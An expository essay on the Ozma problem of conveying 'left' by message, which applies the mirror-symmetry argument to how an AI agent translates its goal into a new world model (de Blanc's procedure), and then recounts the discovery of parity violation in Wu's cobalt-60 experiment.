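The glove-maker could instead define "right" as the side on which the sun rises when you face north. This works on Earth, but the listeners would have to know which of their planet's poles to call north. If they choose the other pole, the sun rises on the other side. We might say that the planet appears to turn anticlockwise when seen from above its north pole, but then we would have to explain "anticlockwise".

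Collins, Diósi and colleagues, in *Quantum Gloves*, explain the difficulty with a spinning disc. Reversing all three axes through the centre of a plain disc moves each point to the opposite side and reverses its velocity. The point previously on that side had the same velocity, so the disc looks unchanged and is therefore not handed. Writing UP on one face and DOWN on the other makes the disc handed, because the reversal exchanges the faces but leaves the spin alone. A planet whose poles we can't tell apart is equivalent to a plain disc here. Earth's poles do differ, with land at one and sea at the other, but the listeners can't see Earth.

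Magnets can't convey "left" to the listeners, even though an electric current deflects a compass needle in the same way everywhere. McMaken describes a rule devised by André-Marie Ampère, in which a little man lies along a wire so that the current runs from his feet to his head. If he faces a compass needle, its north-pointing end (the one that points to the Arctic) will swing towards his left arm, and the other end will swing to the right. The listeners would have to know which end to watch. They could try to label the ends with a coil, but this fails because finding a coil's north pole takes a hand rule, as Alice's looking-glass world shows.

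In a lecture in 1964, Feynman tried using the handed molecules found in living things to explain "left". Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* recounts his imaginary telephone call with a Martian who wants to know where to put the heart in a model of a human being. Sugar from beets rotates polarised light in a fixed direction, and its mirror-image form rotates the light the other way. But the Martian has no beets, and any sugar made by Martian life may be the other form. Sugar made in a laboratory from ingredients that are not handed would contain equal amounts of both forms, whose effects on the light cancel. Proteins and DNA have the same problem, because life elsewhere could have started with the mirror-image versions.

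### Why no message is enough

All such attempts must fail if the laws of nature have mirror symmetry, as was commonly believed until 1957. Gardner considered the possibility that they lack it in a 1952 paper, and he recalls in a preface, reproduced in *Martin Gardner and Physics*, that he ruled it out as "unthinkable". According to *Fermi and the Theory of Weak Interactions* (2014), all laws except those of the weak interaction do have mirror symmetry. The 1957 cobalt experiment used that exception to solve the Ozma problem, so the proof that follows covers only what is possible without the weak interaction.

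Let m be the message and c the listener's circumstances, including the listener's body, tools, planet and visible sky. Let F(m, c) be the glove that the listener ends up making. If the laws have mirror symmetry, reflecting everything that goes into the process also reflects the result, so

F(Pm, Pc) = P F(m, c).

But m is only a series of pulses at certain times. A reflection doesn't change the times, and we can choose a mirror that contains the line of sight to Earth, so that the pulses still arrive from the same direction. This means that Pm = m, and therefore

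F(m, Pc) = P F(m, c).

A mirrored listener who gets the same message makes the mirror-image glove. If the first listener makes a left glove, the mirrored one makes a right glove, so the glove-maker gets what it wants in only one of the two cases. This is true however long or ingenious the message is.

Letting the listener reply doesn't help. The first reply also consists of pulses, so the mirrored listener sends exactly the same one. The glove-maker can't tell which of the two is answering and sends the same second message to both. The same reasoning applies to every later exchange, so however long the conversation lasts, the two listeners will send identical replies and make opposite gloves.

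The listener might also act partly by chance, for instance by tossing a coin. Suppose that in circumstances c the listener makes a left glove with probability q. The mirrored listener then makes a right glove with probability q and a left glove with probability 1 − q. If the two circumstances are equally likely, the overall chance of getting a left glove is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

The q cancels, so the best message does no better than an order for "one glove, either kind". If the first set of circumstances had a probability of 0.9, a message with q = 1 would succeed nine times out of ten. But we would need a reason to think one set more likely than the other. One possible reason is that life on both planets descends from the same handed molecules, but then we would share a handed object, even if neither side knew it.

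The ban on shared objects matters because c has to include every handed thing the listener can observe. Suppose both sides can see the four galaxies that Scientific American's readers proposed. Reflecting the listener's planet but not those galaxies changes how the planet and the galaxies match, just as reflecting the glove but not the wooden hand changed how those two matched. The mirrored listener would see a different arrangement of the same galaxies and would have a reason to act differently. Reflecting the galaxies too would change what the glove-maker sees.

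Under these assumptions, only asymmetric laws or a shared object can settle handedness. *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019) credits the physicist Ernst Mach with arguing in 1886 that only asymmetric laws can distinguish left from right. Using a shared object is consistent with his claim, since the object only lets us say which things match it.

### The missing bit

The listener is missing exactly one bit, the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. James's cube shows why. A listener who knows which labels go on opposite faces can put "top" on any of six faces, "front" on any of the four next to it, and "right" on either of the last two, which makes 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 labelled cubes. A cube has 24 rotations, so this counts each distinct cube 24 times. That leaves 48/24 = 2 different cubes, which are mirror images of each other.

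The same is true of any solid object, or of a whole roomful of them. We can send the distance between every pair of points in the room, which, as with the tetrahedron, settles everything except handedness. If we described the glove-maker's entire workshop this way, with its thousands of gloves, screws and tools, the listeners would be missing only one bit of information. They would build either an exact copy of the workshop or a mirror image of the whole workshop.

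A single shared handed object is then enough to explain the rest. Suppose a glove labelled "left" reached the listeners. They could sort their own gloves at once, and we could explain the handedness of other things by relating them to gloves. For screws, we would send the rule about curled fingers and the thumb. Rules like this survive reflection because they describe only how two handed things are related, so pulses can carry them. With ten kinds of handed object, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to attach the names. Nine rules linking the other kinds to gloves reduce these to two, and the shared glove shows which is correct.

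Lester asks whether every handed object can sensibly be labelled "left" or "right", and suggests that handedness is sometimes more complicated. Such cases make the labels harder to apply, but the listener is missing no more information than before. Huggett's irregular rocks, for example, have no natural left form, yet a listener with an otherwise full description of one still has only two mirror-image forms to choose between.

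Collins and colleagues ask how little we could send and still supply the missing bit. A marked spinning disc works, but it also conveys a direction in space, which nobody asked for. They designed a "quantum glove" from four particles, one of which marks the centre. It uses two quantum states that look the same after any rotation. Reflection leaves the first state, S, unchanged and reverses the sign of the second, A. The two gloves are

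G⁺ = (S + A)/√2 and G⁻ = (S − A)/√2,

so a reflection turns each into the other. The sender prepares what it calls G⁺, and the receiver tests whether the particles are in G⁺ or G⁻. If the result is G⁺, the sender and receiver use axes of the same handedness; if it is G⁻, they use opposite ones. Because rotation has no effect on either state, the particles convey nothing about which way the sender was facing.

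### A radio wave with a twist

The glove-maker's radio might be able to send a handed object after all. A radio wave has an electric field at right angles to its direction of travel. In a circularly polarised wave, the field turns steadily as the wave advances, tracing out a corkscrew. Readers of Scientific American suggested sending such a wave and telling the listeners that its twist is what we mean by "right-handed".

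The listeners could detect the twist with two antenna rods at right angles, the second a quarter of a wavelength further along the wave's path. At a given instant, the field at a distance z along that path is

E = E₀(cos kz, s sin kz, 0),

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and s is +1 for one twist and −1 for the other. At z = 0 the field points along the first axis. A quarter of a wavelength further on, kz = π/2, so the field points along the second axis if s = +1 and the opposite way if s = −1. The listeners don't need to share our convention about which direction of the field counts as positive, because changing it reverses both readings and leaves the twist as it was.

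McMaken notes that two conventions for naming circular polarisation are still in use, so we should describe the corkscrew itself rather than rely on a technical label. A metal dish reverses the twist each time the wave bounces off it, so listeners with an ordinary radio telescope would have to count the reflections between the sky and their antenna.

The method works, but it breaks Gardner's rules because it in effect sends the listener a handed object. The proof relied on Pm = m, which holds for pulses but not for a wave with a twist. A mirrored listener who receives the same right-handed wave is not in a fully mirrored situation, because the wave hasn't been reflected. Collins and colleagues compare a circularly polarised photon (a single particle of light) to their marked disc. The photon's direction of travel corresponds to the arrow from DOWN to UP, and its polarisation corresponds to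 the disc's spin.

In *Quantum gloves*, Gisin distinguishes information from the physical things that carry it. We can represent 0 and 1 with black and white balls or with left and right gloves. Both let us send the same text, but only the gloves can convey handedness. The same applies to the glove-maker's order. If the distant workshop's radio operator passes on only a transcript of the pulses as 0s and 1s, the glove-cutters will have every word of the order and still not know which glove to make.

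## In how many ways can a goal be carried into a mirrored model?

The glove-cutters can't choose a glove because their transcript fits two mirror-image workshops equally well. An agent can face the same difficulty alone when it replaces its world model and has to work out what its goal means in the new one. De Blanc proposed a procedure that finds the translation φ automatically. It works well on his own example, but if the old model has mirror symmetry, the procedure gives two answers that may call for opposite actions.

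### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc writes a model's tables as matrices. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose column j gives the transition probabilities from state j. The output matrix A has one column for each state and one row for each possible observation. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

The map φ can assign each new state a probability distribution over the old states instead of a single old state. The new state's utility is then the average of U under that distribution, and the new utility function is U∘φ.

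In choosing φ, de Blanc wants to use only the structure of the two models and to ignore how anyone has labelled the states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should nearly do so. He also uses a map ψ that leads back from old states to new ones. (His own symbol for it is φ⁻¹, although it need not undo φ exactly.)

Each model should be able to reproduce the other's predictions. We translate a new state into the old model with φ, use that model to predict the effect of action x, and translate the result back with ψ. This should be close to the new model's direct prediction, so ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction. The models' predicted observations should also be close, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁ψ close to A₀.

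De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution and q the approximation, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero when p and q are the same, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. Its unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. For matrices, we add up the divergences of the columns. The total cost of a pair of maps is

C(φ, ψ) = Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ),

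and the procedure looks for the pair with the lowest cost. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each of them, which makes the matrix sizes disagree.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thought it should obviously still go to the right end, though one could make a strained case for the square next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

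His program began with random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the objective function. It got stuck at several local minima, so he kept the best of ten runs. The resulting φ sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It sends the second and fourth squares to the old second and third, and splits the middle square almost evenly between those two (0.503 and 0.496). U∘φ is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as he had hoped.

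De Blanc also observed that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers the original. This is reasonably accurate for the old corridor, where each of the two middle squares comes back as itself about 85% of the time, but overstated for the new one, where the middle square does so only 28% of the time. The errors don't affect the goal, because all the squares between the ends count the same toward it.

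### Why there can be two answers

Suppose that the old model has mirror symmetry. Let σ be the matrix that exchanges each old state with its mirror image, so that σσ = 1. In matrix form, the symmetry means that

σT₀ˣσ = T₀ˣ for every action x, and A₀σ = A₀.

Now take any pair of maps φ and ψ, and replace them with σφ and ψσ. The predictions that pass through the old model stay exactly as they were:

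ψσT₀ˣσφ = ψT₀ˣφ and A₀σφ = A₀φ.

The predictions in the other direction do change. For instance, φT₁ˣψ becomes σφT₁ˣψσ, which has the same entries with the rows and columns in a different order. But we have to compare it with T₀ˣ, and the same reordering leaves T₀ˣ as it was. The divergence therefore compares the same pairs of numbers and has the same total. This works for the observations too, because A₀ = A₀σ. Hence

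C(σφ, ψσ) = C(φ, ψ).

Every translation has a counterpart that predicts equally well. The two give the same goal if U∘σ = U. If every old state is the translation of some new one, they give the same goal only if U∘σ = U.

Allowing U and U∘σ to differ in scale and zero point, which would leave choices unchanged, still leads to the condition U∘σ = U. Such a difference means that U∘σ = aU + b with a positive. Reflecting a second time gives U = a²U + (a + 1)b, so unless U is constant, a must be 1 and b must be 0.

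The workshop model shows the ambiguity in its simplest form. Suppose the new model is the same workshop with the labels LL, LR, RL and RR replaced by the numbers 1 to 4. The bell rings in state 1, so state 1 must be LL or RR. Once we choose one, the effect of turning the glove and the bell's behaviour determine the other three states. Exactly two translations therefore make the models match perfectly, and the agent makes left gloves under one and right gloves under the other.

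There can be more than two exact translations. If the model contains two separate benches, each with its own glove, wooden hand and bell, we can reflect neither bench, either one, or both, which gives four exact translations. Adding a third bell that rings when the first bench's glove fits the second bench's wooden hand would reduce the number to two.

More experience doesn't help. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) proves a similar theorem about two systems that respond to the same set of stimuli, such as colours. For each system, we have a table of how different each pair of stimuli is, and we want to match the two tables without labels. If swapping certain stimuli leaves the first table unchanged, it also leaves the quality of any match unchanged, whatever the sample size or search method. Likewise, the glove-maker would still have two translations however many gloves it turned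 inside out, because it would only get more precise versions of the same symmetrical tables.

### The part of a goal that both translations share

The two translations need not disagree about everything. We can write any utility function as U = U₊ + U₋, where

U₊ = (U + U∘σ)/2 and U₋ = (U − U∘σ)/2.

Reflection leaves the mirror-even part U₊ unchanged and reverses the sign of the mirror-odd part U₋. Lester proves this for measurements in general, and the only property of reflection the proof uses is that doing it twice restores the original. The two translations give the agent U₊ + U₋ and U₊ − U₋, which differ only in the sign of the mirror-odd part.

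Two goals from the workshop split very differently:

| State (glove, wooden hand) | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A left glove" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Its mirror-even part | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Its mirror-odd part | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| "A left glove that fits the hand" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its mirror-even part | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Its mirror-odd part | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |

The mirror-even part of the first goal is the same in every state, so it gives the agent no reason to do anything. The mirror-even part of the second goal is a half-strength preference for a glove that fits, which survives whichever translation the agent uses.

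### The corridor without its labels

De Blanc's corridor doesn't have this ambiguity, because he assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations are fixed features of its body that every model must share. Suppose we try to reverse the corridor, so that the new left end translates to the old right end. At that square the new model gives probability 1 to seeing "left end", while the translated prediction gives it probability 0. The divergence contains the term 1 × ln(1/0), so it is infinite. The reversal also conflicts with the transition matrices, because "move left" would have to carry the agent to the right.

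We can remove these clues one at a time. Suppose first that the agent sees only whether it is at an end or in the middle. The names of the moves still distinguish left from right, so suppose also that the new model calls the moves a and b, and that nobody recorded which of them used to be "left". The procedure now has to match up the moves as well as the states, which goes beyond what de Blanc considered but follows the same principle. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) defines the symmetries of a decision problem as such exchanges of states and actions together. In its example of a robot throwing a ball, if a left-handed throw is the best action with the ball in the left hand, the mirrored throw is best with the ball in the right hand.

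Suppose the new corridor also has four squares, with a leading towards square 1 and b towards square 4. We can read a as "left" and square 1 as the left end, or a as "right" and square 1 as the right end. Both readings predict everything perfectly, so their error is zero. (Reversing only the squares or only the moves still gives infinite error.) The old utilities were 0, 0, 0, 1 from left to right, so the agent walks to square 4 under the first reading and to square 1 under the second.

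Now add a draught. In the old model, the agent feels it with probability 0.6 at the left end and 0.4 at the right end, and never in the middle. The new model has the same probabilities at squares 1 and 4. The first reading still costs nothing. Under the second, each end has the wrong probability, and the divergence for one end is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.2 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081 nats.

We count this four times because there are two ends and the total cost compares the observations in both directions. The reversal adds about 0.32 nats in total, which is enough for the procedure to favor the first reading.

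A weaker draught gives a much weaker preference. If the probabilities are ½ + ε and ½ − ε, the total cost of the reversal is

8ε ln[(1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)] ≈ 32ε²,

so a tenth of the asymmetry gives about a hundredth of the cost. This matters because the agent has to learn the new probabilities from experience. Suppose it stands at one end, knows the old probabilities, and wants odds of 20 to 1 about which end it is at. With 0.6 and 0.4, it needs about 37 observations on average. With 0.51 and 0.49, it needs about 3,700.

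In theory, almost any irregularity in the data is enough to distinguish it from its mirror image. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) studies how to match the internal representations of two systems when we don't know which items correspond. Each symmetry of the data produces a rival match, which only known pairs of items can rule out. But exact symmetries are easily broken. A mirror symmetry requires the data to be equally dense at every point and its mirror image, and a few well-placed bumps in the density are enough to remove every symmetry.

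I find this less reassuring for a goal than for a match between data sets, because a procedure that always picks the best-scoring translation can completely reverse the goal after a negligible change in the model. When the draught's probability at square 1 drops from 0.501 to 0.499, the scores of the two readings hardly change, but their ranking switches, and the agent walks to the opposite end of the corridor.

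### Tossing a coin or taking the average

When the two translations score equally well, the agent could pick one at random. De Blanc's program would in effect do this already, since it starts from random maps and would settle on whichever translation it reached. Something similar happens in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021), where an agent learns a task from one demonstration by an expert with a different body. The method compares distances within the expert's behaviour with distances within the agent's own, so it can recover the right behaviour only up to an isometry, a map that preserves distances, such as a reflection. The practical remedy is to run the method from several random starting points until one run finds the right behaviour. Recognising that run requires a measure of success that the demonstration did not supply.

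The alternative is to average the two utility functions. The average, (U + U∘σ)/2, is the mirror-even part of U, so it keeps what the two translations have in common and discards the rest. The corridor agent gets the utilities ½, 0, 0, ½ and is equally content at either end. The glove-maker gets ½ in every state, so its preference for left gloves disappears.

If the two translations are equally likely to be right, their average is the expected utility of each state, and no other policy can do better by that standard. Suppose the workshop can also produce a pair of gloves, one for each hand, which the original goal values at 0.7. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a translation makes a single glove, worth 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong, or ½ on average. An agent that averages makes the pair and gets 0.7 either way. Tossing a coin does as well as averaging only when no such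 compromise is available.

Averaging also copes better with weak evidence. If the agent gives the first translation a probability of q, the expected utility is

qU + (1 − q)U∘σ = U₊ + (2q − 1)U₋.

At q = ½ the mirror-odd part vanishes, and it returns gradually as the evidence improves. If the agent can make only single gloves, it makes left ones as soon as q is above ½. If it can also make a pair, it doesn't switch to left gloves until q is above 0.7. So the sudden reversal at the draughty corridor's tipping point no longer harms the agent much, because near that point it has little confidence in either end and will accept any reasonable compromise.

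A programmer might also assume from the start that the goal has no mirror-odd part. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example where this helps. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button on one of the squares. A human evaluator watches from below, so part of the hand's position is hidden, and the task is to infer the evaluator's values from the feedback. Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator doesn't care about the orientation of the scene, which reduces the sixteen arrangements of hand and button to three, with the hand on the button, beside it or diagonally across from it. This assumption removes the ambiguity that the feedback would otherwise leave about the evaluator's values.

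The assumption that orientation doesn't matter is sensible for someone who just wants the button pressed. But the glove-maker's customers do care about orientation, and a system built on this assumption could not represent what they want.

### Doesn't the agent's body settle it?

One could object that the ambiguity is artificial, because a real agent has a body whose left and right motors are connected to different wires, and those wires don't change places when the agent revises its beliefs. De Blanc makes this assumption himself, and it does remove the ambiguity in his corridor.

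Some experimental evidence suggests that a system's sense of left and right can depend on the layout of its inputs. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) tests AI models that answer questions about pictures. These models divide a picture into patches and give each patch a code for its column. The experimenters reversed the column codes in the part of the model that processes the picture, without changing any pixels. On questions that the main models handled consistently, this changed 83.3% to 95.4% of the answers about left and right, but only 4.4% to 7.8% of those about up and down. In most cases the models gave the same answer as when the picture itself was flipped.

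The layout of the inputs can serve as an anchor, but it is only as reliable as the wiring. If the codes are reversed, as when a camera is fitted the wrong way round, a system that relies on them will still answer, but with left and right swapped.

The objection also assumes that some part of the body treats the two sides differently, but none of the glove-maker's actions or observations is handed. Even if they never change, there will still be two translations of zero cost. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent embedded in its world has to appear in its own world model. If the model includes the glove-maker's body, and one arm is stronger than the other, that may break the symmetry. A perfectly symmetrical body would not break it, because the body could be reflected along with the rest of the model.

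Even a lopsided body doesn't help if it doesn't persist. De Blanc lists replacing an agent's sensors or motors among the problems he leaves open. If engineers swap all of them at once and keep no record of which new wire does the job of which old one, the agent is in the same position as the corridor agent with moves a and b. If they replace them one at a time, the agent can compare each new part with the old ones still in place, so the ambiguity never arises.

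The same problem arises when one agent passes its goal to another. The second agent can't interpret the first one's wiring, so, like Gardner's distant listeners, it lacks the one bit needed to tell which side the first calls left. If both agents can examine the same glove, or the same corner of a room, they can agree on which side is left.

### Do ordinary surroundings break the tie?

The workshop and the corridor are tiny models. A model of a whole town would contain writing, clocks, cars that keep to one side of the road and people who mostly use their right hands. The mirror image of that model probably wouldn't predict as well.

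To measure how lopsided ordinary photographs are, Lin, Sun and colleagues (*Visual Chirality*, 2020) trained a neural network to tell original photographs from horizontally flipped ones, using 700,000 pictures of people from Instagram. It was right 92% of the time on new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. It was helped by traces that image compression leaves near the edges of a picture. Accuracy fell to 80% when the researchers used randomly placed crops to make those traces less useful. It was 74% without pictures that contained text. On a more general collection of photographs, the networks were right only 55% to 59% of the time.

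Apart from text, the useful clues included which side shirts button on, watches (which people usually wear on the left wrist) and the way people hold their phones. Even faces contained clues, perhaps because about twice as many people parted their hair one way as the other.

Handed objects alone don't produce this effect. Lin and colleagues distinguish an object's handedness from visual chirality, a property of a collection of images that measures how much the frequency of each image differs from that of its mirror image. Left and right hands appear about equally often, so a picture of a hand alone is little help in telling whether the picture has been mirrored. A hand holding a pencil is more informative, because most people write with their right hand. For the same reason, a heap of gloves would help the glove-maker if it held twice as many left gloves as right, but not if it held equal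 numbers.

In the experiment, the researchers also told the network which training pictures they had flipped, an advantage that an agent may lack. Two more recent systems had no such labels. Wang, Weißberg and Bernard (2026), in *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Semantic Left-Right Understanding of In-the-Wild Images*, trained a network to mark the left and right sides of people, animals and vehicles in photographs. It marked 83.8% and 86.3% of the test points correctly on two standard collections. The scoring allowed the names "left" and "right" to be swapped for a whole collection at once, and given that single swap, the labels were consistent from one kind of object to another. An earlier method scored 70.1% on the first collection when the names could be swapped separately for each kind of object, but 64.0% when the same choice had to apply to all of them.

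That exchange is needed because the training could not favour either way of assigning the two labels. It rewarded the network for giving opposite labels to a picture and its flipped copy, for keeping neighbouring points on the same side, and for making the two sides about equal in size. Reversing every label leaves all of these scores unchanged.

Weißberg, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Informative and Agnostic Feature Disentanglement for 3D Shapes*, use a similar score for models of human and animal bodies. Their system gives every point on a body one number for its side and a separate description that is meant to be the same for matching points, such as the two thumbs. It labelled about 92% of points correctly on a large benchmark, but a system that got every label wrong would have scored 100%.

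This suggests that ordinary surroundings can usually break the tie, provided the old model already connects them with left and right. The draught helped the corridor agent only because the old model included which end was draughtier. Similarly, an agent whose old model includes the fact that most people wear a watch on the left wrist can recover "left" by checking which wrist people in the new model usually wear a watch on.

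However, it recovers the side on which people wear their watches. If the new model describes a town whose people prefer the other wrist, and the agent has no better clue, de Blanc's procedure will choose the reversed translation and the agent will make right gloves. Several independent clues would make this mistake less likely, and a law of nature that favoured one hand everywhere would be a better guide than any local custom. But if the new model reverses the watches, the writing, the customers and every other clue together, the procedure will match each of them with its mirror image, and the agent will make gloves for the other hand.

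## What did the discovery of parity violation change?

Rearranging a town's watches and signs would not reverse a law of nature that favoured one hand, but in early 1956 hardly any physicist believed such a law was possible. According to the American Physical Society's history article *October 1956* (2022), physicists thought mirror symmetry held for gravity, electromagnetism, the strong force that binds nuclei together, and the weak force. Within a year they knew the weak force was an exception. The glove-maker could then order a left glove by radio, although the order might still go wrong if the listener was made of antimatter.

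### One particle or two?

The doubts began with two particles, the theta and the tau, that seemed to have the same mass and lifetime. But the theta decayed into two pions (light, short-lived particles) and the tau into three.

In quantum mechanics, a state can have a parity of +1 or −1, the factor that multiplies its wave function when we reverse all three axes. A pion has parity −1. The pions' motion around one another doesn't change the answer here, so we can ignore it and multiply their parities. Two pions have parity (−1)² = +1, and three have (−1)³ = −1. If the laws have mirror symmetry, parity can't change during a decay, so the theta and the tau had to be different particles. But then it was hard to explain why they were alike in everything else.

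Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, considered the alternative that there was only one particle (now called the kaon) and that its decay did not conserve parity. They didn't think the puzzle proved this, because physicists still knew so little about such particles. They reviewed the existing evidence for mirror symmetry and found firm evidence for the strong and electromagnetic forces, but none for the weak force.

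This was surprising, because physicists had studied one weak process, beta decay, for decades. In the usual kind of beta decay, a neutron in a nucleus turns into a proton, and the nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino. Lee and Yang wrote a general theory of the process. Some of its terms had mirror symmetry, with strengths they called C, and others lacked it, with strengths C′. The theory's predictions for the existing experiments contained C² and C′² but never the product CC′, so the same results could come from a theory with no asymmetric terms or from one in which those terms were as strong as the others.

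The product CC′ appears only when an experiment measures something mirror-odd, a number whose sign reverses in a mirror. The earlier experiments had measured energies and the angles between pairs of particles, which are the same in a mirror. Lester gives a more recent example of the same limitation. When electrons and positrons (the electron's antiparticles) collide to make a Z boson, which then decays into two muons, the negative muon does not go forwards and backwards equally often relative to the incoming electron. A law with perfect mirror symmetry could have the same effect if outgoing particles tended to follow incoming ones of the same charge, because the angle between the electron and the muon is the same in a mirror. The effect therefore does not by itself show parity violation, though physicists often cite it as evidence.

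### A quantity that reverses in a mirror

Lee and Yang suggested lining up the spins of radioactive nuclei, such as cobalt-60, and checking whether the electrons come out more often in one direction along the spin axis than in the other.

Physicists represent a spin by an arrow along its axis. To find the arrow's direction, take a point on the spinning body at r = (1, 0, 0) with velocity v = (0, 1, 0). The arrow is the cross product

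s = r × v = (0, 0, 1).

Suppose an electron leaves in the direction opposite to s, so that e = (0, 0, −1) and s·e = −1. Reversing all three axes changes r to (−1, 0, 0) and v to (0, −1, 0). The two minus signs cancel in the cross product, so s stays the same. But e becomes (0, 0, 1), so s·e changes from −1 to +1.

An ordinary mirror in the plane x = 0 also gives s·e = +1 because, as Forman describes, it reverses the spin but leaves the electron's direction unchanged.

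If θ is the angle between the spin and the electron's direction, the number of electrons per unit of solid angle is proportional to

1 + α cos θ.

A reflection changes the sign of cos θ, so mirror symmetry requires α = 0. A fraction ½ + α/4 of the electrons leave in the hemisphere the spin points toward, and ½ − α/4 leave in the opposite hemisphere.

Most physicists expected α to be zero. Feynman gave the physicist Norman Ramsey odds of 50 to 1 against an asymmetry, according to lecture slides from TRIUMF, a Canadian accelerator laboratory.

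### The cobalt experiment

Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University did the test with a group at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, which had the equipment and experience to line up nuclei at very low temperatures. Ralph Hudson, a member of the team, describes the work in NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics*.

At ordinary temperatures, heat keeps the nuclei pointing in random directions. To cool the nuclei, the team grew a layer of cobalt-60 about a twentieth of a millimetre thick on a crystal of cerium magnesium nitrate. They magnetised the crystal in a field of about 2.3 tesla while liquid helium carried away the heat. They then thermally isolated the crystal and removed the field, which cooled it to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero. Finally, they raised a coil around the vessel, and the coil's weaker field lined up most of the cobalt nuclei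 with their spin arrows parallel to it.

The electrons could not get through the walls of the vessel, so the team placed a small anthracene crystal inside it, about two centimetres above the cobalt. The crystal flashed when an electron hit it, and a transparent rod more than a metre long carried the flashes up to a detector. Each nucleus also emits gamma rays after it decays, and lined-up nuclei emit different amounts towards their poles and their equators. The team measured this difference with two gamma counters outside the vessel and used it to work out the polarisation, which was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 for nuclei pointing at random to 1 for nuclei perfectly lined up.

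In *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) compared the counts when the coil's field pointed up and when it pointed down. Reversing the field reverses the spins, which has the same effect as building a mirror-image apparatus and turning it over. Mirror symmetry would have made the counts equal, but more electrons went against the spin than along it. For electrons moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, α was about −0.4, so by the formula above, about 60% of them left on the side opposite the spin.

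These figures underestimate the effect, because the nuclei were only partly lined up and the electrons were moving well below the speed of light. The TRIUMF slides give the formula α = A·P·v/c, where P is the polarisation, v/c is the electron's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and A lies between −1 and 1. If A = −1, then α = −0.36, which is close to the measured value, so the effect was about as large as it could be. In his 1964 lecture *Symmetry in Physical Law*, Feynman called it a mystery that right and left are almost indistinguishable in nature, yet completely lopsided in this one weak effect.

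Several checks tested whether something else had caused the difference. As the crystal warmed up over about six minutes, the asymmetry disappeared along with the difference in the gamma rays. Once the crystal was warm, the direction of the field no longer mattered. Reversing the field used for cooling did not change the sign of the asymmetry, so leftover magnetism was not responsible. The team also dried some cobalt solution on a plastic disc, where the nuclei would not get cold enough to line up, and saw no large asymmetry.

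Experiments with muons soon confirmed the result. At Columbia, Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich heard of Wu's preliminary results and stopped a beam of positive muons in carbon. The muons decayed into positrons, whose directions followed the distribution 1 + a cos θ, with θ measured from the muons' original direction and a about −1/3. In an experiment published in 1958, Maurice Goldhaber, Lee Grodzins and Andrew Sunyar found that the neutrino's spin points against its motion. They used a europium nucleus that absorbs one of its atom's electrons and emits a neutrino, leaving a samarium nucleus that emits a gamma ray. They inferred the direction of the neutrino's spin from the gamma ray's circular polarization. On a scale where +1 is right-handed and −1 is left-handed, they got −1 with an uncertainty of about 10%. TRIUMF still describes this as the best direct measurement.

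At first, the neutrino seemed to be the cause of parity violation. But Feynman noticed in 1957 that it could not explain every case, since the tau decays into pions without producing a neutrino. Quanta Magazine's *How the Universe Differs From Its Mirror Image* describes the modern view, in which the weak force acts only on left-handed particles. More precisely, the part of the force responsible for beta decay acts only on left-handed particles and right-handed antiparticles. The theory has held up well. In 2018 a group at TRIUMF measured A for potassium-37 as −0.5707 ± 0.0019, compared with a prediction of −0.5706 ± 0.0007.

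### How to order a left glove by radio

The earlier proof that no message could explain "left" depended on the assumption that F(Pm, Pc) = P F(m, c), meaning that a fully mirrored listener would get fully mirrored results. This assumption fails if the listener does Wu's experiment, so the glove-maker can send the following instructions as pulses.

1. Learn our numbers from groups of pulses, and our names for the elements from a list of their atomic weights. (Feynman suggested this way of starting.)
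2. Take cobalt with 27 protons and 33 neutrons in each nucleus. Wind a wire into a coil around it, pass a steady current through the wire, and cool the cobalt to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero.
3. Count the electrons that the cobalt emits towards each end of the coil. One end will receive more than the other.
4. Look along the coil from the end that receives fewer, so that most of the emitted electrons fly away from you.
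5. The electrons in the wire are now circulating in the direction we call clockwise. As they pass the top of the coil, they are moving to your right. Your left is the other side.
6. Hold a glove with its fingers up and its palm facing you. If the thumb is on your left, it is a left glove.

We can check the fifth step by starting with the cobalt. Most of the electrons it emits travel opposite to the spins, which are parallel to the field. If those electrons fly away from us, the field must point towards us. By the right-hand rule, the current producing that field runs anticlockwise as we see it. Physicists define the direction of a current as the way positive charge would move, so the electrons in the wire, which are negative, move clockwise.

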